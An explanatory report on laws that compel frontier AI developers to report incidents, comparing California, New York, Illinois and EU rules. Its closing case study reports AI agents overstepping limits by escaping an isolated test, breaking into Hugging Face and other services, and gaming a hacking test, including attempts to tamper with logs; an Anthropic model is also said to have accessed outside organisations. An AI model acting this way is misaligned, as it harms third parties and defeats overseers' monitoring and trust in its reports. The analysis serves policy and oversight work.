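# Legal powers to compel information from frontier AI developers and to restrict their models

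## Voluntary cooperation and legal compulsion in frontier AI safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Such models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that write code and operate computers. A few companies, known as developers, train them. Governments worry that these models could, among other dangers, give expert help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks that no person directs. To learn about such dangers and act on them, officials can ask developers to cooperate or compel them by law. Until 2025 they mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules in force for frontier developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

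### What developers know and outsiders do not

The company that trained a frontier model holds much of the information an official would want about it. Developers test a model before release to see, for example, whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a corporate network, and they largely decide how much of the results to publish. They also use new models internally before releasing them, and if a model evades monitoring at that stage, the evidence is in the company's own logs. Break-ins at the company are just as hard to detect from outside. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can reliably take the copy back.

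Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why outsiders need information from AI developers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both accounts come from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised. The victims could examine their own systems, but only the developers could say how the models had behaved before the intrusions and what earlier tests had shown about them.

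Speed matters because an organisation with an intruder in its network needs to change its passwords and repair the flaw while the intruder may still have access. Police have a better chance of finding stolen weights before copies spread. If a model has found a way around its monitoring, other developers with similar monitoring need to check theirs. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, states that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when threatening capabilities emerge. The act allows 15 days for an ordinary report and 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

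### Coordination without powers of command

Computer security specialists have relied on trust to deal with a similar problem for decades. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted a sizeable part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center. When someone reports a software flaw to the centre, its staff check the report, work out which companies' products contain the flaw and contact those companies privately. The companies then normally have 45 days to prepare a fix before the centre publishes an advisory.

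The centre has no power to make a company answer questions, hand over its code or withdraw a product. Companies cooperate because the centre offers them technical analysis, a channel to other affected firms, and a publication date they can plan for. The arrangement depends on confidentiality, because a company would be more hesitant to send a report if it expected the report to reach a prosecutor.

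This works less well for an incident inside an AI company. In ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw often works somewhere else, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to respond. An internal AI incident may have no outside witness. A coordinator without legal powers then depends on the developer to volunteer information that could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. Outside help is probably less useful too, since few outside teams know a frontier model as well as the staff who trained it.

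### Four kinds of binding power

The law can require a developer to report information, produce documents, open a model to testing, or change or remove the model. These powers differ mainly in how much the authority must know before it can use them.

A duty to report applies even when the authority suspects nothing. The statute describes a type of event, and the developer must tell the authority within a fixed time when one happens. But the developer is the first to judge whether an event fits the description, and the descriptions can be narrow. Under SB 53, for instance, loss of control over a model counts in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury.

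Officials who can demand documents or answers choose what to ask, so they can investigate events that no reporting duty covers. In the EU they use a request for information; in the United States they usually use a subpoena, a demand that a court can enforce. But they have to know enough to ask, and they still receive the company's own record. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents came after both companies had volunteered documents. The office had judged those documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny.

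Access for testing makes officials less dependent on the company's account, because they or experts working for them can examine the model directly. Testing requires skilled staff, computing power and secure arrangements, and its results cover only the conditions the testers thought to try.

Only an order to change or remove a model addresses the danger directly. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act covers mitigation measures and three ways to limit a model's availability. Restriction limits who can get the model or on what terms, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall takes the model back from those who already have it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a recall can amount to switching off access, but a recall order cannot retrieve every copy of weights the public has already downloaded. Mistaken orders are also harmful, since an order against a safe model cuts off customers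 who may have built their work around it.

### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The count includes later rounds of training that modify an existing model. Performing that many operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, or a little under four months on ten thousand such chips.

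The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth as much. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model above this threshold carries systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the EU market or society as a whole. The developer, which the Act calls a "provider", may try to rebut the presumption.

The states add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

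Civil penalties for failing to report also apply only to developers above the revenue threshold in SB 53, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company below that threshold that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must therefore report incidents but faces no civil penalty under these acts if it doesn't. Such companies may be rare because training at that scale is so expensive, but a well-funded start-up with little revenue could be one.

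Computation is a useful test because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows early whether the law will apply. But it measures the effort put into training, which may not match the danger a model poses. California acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

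### The authorities and what each may do

The AI Office is the only one of these authorities that holds all four powers under a law written for AI. Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The firm adds that the EU's recent postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems did not change these dates. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

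Even so, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where those are not enough. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman took a harder tone, telling reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

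The American states have built systems that mostly receive information. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT has opened registration for large developers ahead of the January deadline, and the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT got its first full-time hire in September 2026, and the governor also spoke of possibly requiring an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Illinois gave the work to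 its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither act lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in the category.

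All three states borrowed confidentiality from the trust-based model by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but they did not keep the reports from enforcers. Illinois requires developers to send each report to both the agency and the attorney general, and New York's office must consider passing reports on to the state's attorney general.

Unlike the others in this group, the US Commerce Department draws its strongest power from trade law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence before certain technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. It can impose that requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is informed" letter. The federal government used export controls to order a model offline in June 2026.

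| Authority | Reports | Documents | Testing | Change or removal | Effective dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Formal requests for information | Access to models for evaluation | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026. Older models: 2 August 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | No general power in SB 53 | None in SB 53 | None in SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
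| California Attorney General | Protected reports from developers' employees | Subpoenas under general state law | None in SB 53 | None in SB 53; can sue for penalties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's DIGIT | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk | Disclosure statements; may add reporting duties by rule | None in the RAISE Act | None in the RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
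| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk | Disclosure statements; redacted audit reports | None; private auditors check compliance | None in the Illinois act | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US Commerce Department | No incident-reporting statute for frontier developers | Records and subpoenas in export matters | By agreement with developers | Licence requirements on exports | Export Control Reform Act: August 2018 |

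### From promises to statutes

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for recommendations, and their report became the basis of SB 53 (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The experts' report stressed transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

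New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Amendments of 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to California's SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from their bill.

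## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

When something goes wrong with a frontier model, the company that trained it is the first to decide whether the law requires a report. A compliance officer has to work out whether the law covers the company and the model, whether the event fits the law's definition, whom to tell and by when, and what to write. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in almost identical words, so most of the analysis for one state applies to the other two. The EU's definition is different, so the officer has to check it separately.

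### Whether the law covers the company and the model

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text of SB 53, whose reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer". The term includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it, so a company can come under the act before it has finished its first frontier model. But the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computation, which leaves it unclear whether a model counts during its first training run.

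Once a model has passed the threshold, the duty to report applies whether or not the company has released it. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

New York's act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The New York State Senate's text also exempts accredited colleges doing academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A company that offers its chatbot to New Yorkers is unlikely to avoid the act on either ground. The Illinois General Assembly's text does not limit its reporting duty by location. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but do not require them to.

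### The four events that count

In all three states, a critical safety incident is any one of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

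Stolen weights or a loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. If nobody is hurt, even the theft of a complete set of weights is not reportable on this ground. This makes the officer's decision difficult, because the harm may come months later and in another country. The company may have nothing to report when it discovers the theft, and it may never learn of an injury that would make the theft reportable.

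The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An unsupervised agent that stole $900 million from bank customers would not meet the $1 billion threshold. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed one patient would not meet the 50-person threshold, and the death would not be reportable under the other headings because nobody had lost control of the model.

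The acts exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois also specify that a fall in a company's share value is not property damage.

The meaning of "materialization" of a catastrophic risk is less clear when the damage stops early. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen, and doctors contain the outbreak after three deaths. The most natural reading is that the catastrophic risk has not materialized, because no more than 50 people were harmed. One could also argue that the risk did materialize and that luck limited the damage, so a cautious officer would report the incident.

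Deception is the only event on the list that requires no injury or damage, but the model has to deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer or another company does not count. A model that exploits a software flaw to leave its test environment, without disguising what it is doing, may not have used "deceptive techniques". The behaviour must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, so the officer has to use the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion again, this time to judge whether harm on that scale has become more likely. The acts give no method for making that judgement.

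The exclusion for evaluations exists because developers deliberately provoke deception to study it, and a successful safety test could otherwise have to be reported to the state. But it applies only to the deception category, and only where the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July 2026, which measured hacking ability, but the exclusion in the text is narrower. A model that deceived its developer during a test of some other skill would arguably still meet the definition, and a loss of control that injured someone would be reportable even if it happened during a test.

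### How California's definition became narrower

The July 2025 draft of SB 53, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), would have made more incidents reportable than the enacted version does. It covered unauthorised access to weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control if it damaged someone's property or cost them money, and deception even if it wasn't shown to increase catastrophic risk. The enacted version is broader on one point, because it sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people, while the draft set it at more than 100.

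The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53*, lists the narrowing of various definitions among the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

The gap became a political issue in the summer of 2026, after California's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a fair account of the text, but it fits less well with the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Much of that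 evidence will come late, because the definition mostly covers incidents only after someone has been hurt.

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed the state's first attempt at such a law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposed wording covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would bring in events that had not yet caused any injury. But the proposal covered only threats to third parties, so a model that escaped its restrictions and stayed inside the developer's own network might still go unreported.

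OpenAI made the request with only days left in California's legislative session, and there is no sign that lawmakers amended the incident definition before the session ended. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, they dealt with independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still said California needed to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

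### Whom to tell and by when

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's emergency office. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Reports go to DIGIT in New York, and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. California's starts when the incident is discovered, and a company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its investigators reach a conclusion. That argument would not work in Illinois, where the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its internal investigation is still going on.

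Under New York's act, the time limit for reporting runs from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The safer reading is that it runs from whichever comes first. A company might claim that it may choose the later one, but the reasonable-belief test would then have very little effect.

All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. Depending on the danger, that authority could be the police or a public safety agency, and it need not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

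A weakness of the emergency rule is that it applies only to critical safety incidents, and stolen weights or loss of control count as one only after someone has died or been injured. If thieves took a model's weights and announced that they would use them against a hospital the next day, the theft alone would not trigger the 24-hour deadline. Only deception by a model can trigger it before anyone has been harmed. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but these provisions would not require it to.

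### What the report contains

California and New York ask for the same four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Illinois includes the same four items in its reporting system, but lists only the first three as required in a developer's disclosure.

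A developer could meet these requirements in one paragraph. It does not have to name the model, estimate how many people the incident affected, explain the cause or describe its response. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report, but none of the three acts requires one. In New York, DIGIT may write rules that require further information after an incident. The acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

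Both developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through California's online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Public reports could help when the victim of an incident knows more than the developer has disclosed, though outsiders will often struggle to show that an event meets the definition.

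If federal law also comes to require incident reports, the acts allow each state to accept reporting under a federal standard at least as strict as its own, so that a developer need not follow two sets of rules. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report when they file it with the federal authorities. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

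The public will learn about incidents mainly through annual summaries that omit company names. California's emergency office must start producing them on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028, and Illinois has until 1 January 2029. A report of zero incidents would be hard to interpret. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local.

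### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers send the state regular summaries whether or not an incident has occurred. These confidential summaries cover any assessment a developer has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

The default interval is three months, but developers can propose another. California lets a developer specify any reasonable schedule if it informs the emergency office in writing. New York and Illinois require the authority to agree.

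These summaries could alert officials to a problem before it becomes a reportable incident. A developer might mention that a model had repeatedly tried to get around its monitoring. But the duty covers risk assessments, and a summary of one can leave out individual events. The acts set no minimum content for the summaries. An official who wanted the underlying test results or logs would have to obtain them some other way.

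### What New York's amendments removed

The 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act repealed the whole article that the legislature passed in June 2025 and replaced it with a new one. Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline but changed what it applies to, so the June 2025 text no longer gives the right test for whether an incident must be reported.

In the 2025 bill, the term "safety incident" covered actual critical harm, the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The other events were reportable if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. New York therefore kept the shorter reporting deadline but applied it to far fewer events.

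The bill would also have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped this prohibition. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the original act also required annual safety reviews. The final version lowers the fines and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, omits audits and whistleblower protections.

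California similarly weakened its proposed requirements. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. In July 2025, committee amendments to SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they retained that ability. The enacted list of what a developer must publish omits even this disclosure.

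None of the three state acts gives an official the power to halt a model. If a developer reported that its model had deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, the office receiving the report could review it and pass it to other agencies. But the office could not use the act to order the developer to stop training the model, delay its release or switch it off.

### What the Illinois audits will and will not check

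From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, meaning that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

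The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and public transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The framework must describe the company's procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, so an auditor will examine whether the company has these procedures and follows them. The act does not require the auditor to certify that the company has reported every incident, but an auditor reading internal records might well find an unreported one.

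### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about these incidents, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

Under Article 3 of the Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes at least one of these harms, even indirectly:

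- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than the American one. One death is enough, even if nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, so it would cover the chatbot whose medical advice killed a patient. Property damage must be serious but need not approach $1 billion. The definition also covers breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, which the state acts do not.

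The definition refers to an AI "system", however, while Article 55 regulates developers of "models". The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, and that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system. The mismatch should therefore make little difference for a chatbot or agent in public use, but a model that causes trouble inside a developer's training environment is harder to classify.

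"Without undue delay" also gives a compliance officer no date to put in the calendar. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, fills this in for the companies that have signed it. They can rely on the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its deadlines for an initial report depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
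- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspected causal link is enough if it is reasonably likely. The developer has 2 days to report a critical infrastructure failure, such as a failed power grid, and 10 days to report a death. These limits follow the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

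The code adds cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3 does not list. A signatory would be taking a risk if it did not report a theft of weights on the ground that the theft had not yet harmed anyone and so was not a serious incident. If that argument were right, a separate deadline for such thefts would have little point. A developer that has not signed the code has a stronger case for waiting, because the code does not bind it.

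The code also calls for much more reporting than the state laws do. An initial report gives the dates, the resulting harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also sets out what the developer has done or plans to do in response, and what the developer recommends the authorities do. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. By then the developer must also have analysed the root cause, including any failure of its safeguards.

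### The same incident under four laws

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that someone has used stolen weights from its frontier model to attack a hospital's computers, seriously injuring a patient. The developer operates in California, New York and Illinois and has signed the EU code. It must report the incident to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, 4 March. Under the EU code, it has until Saturday 6 March to report a cybersecurity breach, or until Wednesday 3 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. California's ordinary deadline is Tuesday 16 March. If the attack is continuing and puts other patients in imminent danger, the states' emergency rule gives the developer until Tuesday morning, 2 March, to alert an appropriate authority.

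If the hospital's staff had blocked the attack and nobody had been hurt, the three state duties would not apply, even though the same person would still have the weights and might try again. Under the EU code, the developer would probably still have five days to report the theft.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
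| Harm that triggers a report | Injury or death from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm | The same as California | The same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
| Reportable before harm | Some deception of the developer by a model | The same as California | The same as California | Serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code |
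| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
| Start of the clock | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement, under the code |
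| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same as California | The same as California | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional, unless DIGIT requires more by rule | Optional | Updates every four weeks and a final report, under the code |

### Near misses that the definitions leave out

The theft of model weights with no known victim is probably the most important near miss that the state definitions leave out. A report is most useful before copies of the weights spread, but the acts don't require one until someone is injured.

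A model might break out of its restrictions and into someone else's computers without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage. The state acts cover such a break-in only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the definition requires. EU law may cover it if it exposes personal data, because that could infringe fundamental rights. The code also has a category for cybersecurity breaches, which applies to its signatories.

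The four laws generally do not require developers to report foiled misuse. If a model gave a user expert help with a biological weapon and the police arrested that user before the weapon was released, the developer would have learned that its safeguards had failed against one of the dangers these laws exist to prevent. It would still have no incident to report in any of the three states, because the catastrophic risk had not materialised, and usually none in the EU, because the failure had not led to one of the listed harms.

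If every near miss were reportable, a small state office could not examine every failed escape, because developers run very large numbers of tests, many of them meant to make models misbehave. Companies would also have to judge what might have happened, and they would do so differently. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 suggests a workable middle course, at least for model weights, because whether somebody copied them without permission is a question of fact.

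The EU code treats near misses only as supporting information in reports of serious incidents. A developer reporting such an incident must include any connected patterns it has found through monitoring, and these can include data on earlier near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn from these reports that a model had come close to causing harm several times, but only after the model has caused harm.

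## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, tested against each reporting law

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They left it, broke into Hugging Face and searched there for answers to the test, though nobody at OpenAI had directed them to.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. OpenAI later added that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data".

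### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It told law enforcement and then the public, without knowing whose model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's admission came five days after that public announcement. The dates on OpenAI's side come from a statement it published on 21 July and updated a week later (OpenAI, 2026), and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

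| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew or learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges messages without permission and reaches the internet | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team, which does not yet see the wider problem |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
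| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | The public; law enforcement already has a report |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public; OpenAI has also notified Hugging Face |
| 28 July | OpenAI says the unreleased model was an internal research prototype, and that agents also used four accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI is notifying the owners of the services |
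| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | The public |

OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A reporting duty would not have helped during that period, because the people required to report did not know there was anything to report.

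METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, conducted the outside investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it.

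*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, including by trying to tamper with logs. The report also notes that OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the signs in late May and the agents' last days of activity inside OpenAI's own network.

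### California's SB 53

California's emergency office found no report due because the break-in did not meet the four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The 
size of the models was probably not the obstacle, since OpenAI described the research model that did most of the damage as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

The first part concerns model weights. Hugging Face reported the loss of datasets and credentials, not weights. The agents did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but nobody was hurt, so the first part would not be met even if they had copied a model's weights from it.

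The agents' conduct fits the second part, catastrophic harm, but the damage they caused was too small. The act lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct it covers. But nobody was killed or seriously injured, and rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials costs far less than $1 billion.

The third is loss of control. OpenAI wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and this event is hard to describe as anything else, but again nobody was hurt.

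The fourth part, deception of the developer, does not require an injury and is the hardest to decide. An agent that tampers with logs may well be using deceptive techniques. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, since this one tested hacking rather than deception. The developer's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" also makes it harder to argue that the incident showed no increase in catastrophic risk.

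There are two good answers to this. The agents seem to have acted to get a better test score, so they deceived the scoring system rather than OpenAI's controls or monitoring, which the act mentions. Much of the conduct was also not hidden. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded from a conference talk by two OpenAI employees that concealment was not the main problem, since some agents appeared to recognise in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. The emergency office was probably right on balance, but a cautious compliance officer would have been uneasy about this part.

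The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have led to a different result, because it covered loss of control that cost someone money, and Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and bring in outside forensic specialists.

If a report had been due, the 15 days would probably have run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, to 4 August. OpenAI went public two weeks before that deadline, so the public learned of the incident before the state would have been entitled to a report. That happened only because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI chose to come forward. KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to disclose it, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

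### New York's RAISE Act from January 2027

If the same break-in happened in January 2027, New York's law would not require a report either, because its definition matches California's. If that law had required a report in July 2026, OpenAI's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July.

The act also requires a link to New York. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet this requirement if New Yorkers could use it. An internal research model has no customers, so whether it met the requirement would depend on where its developers and servers were. The result in Illinois would be the same as in California.

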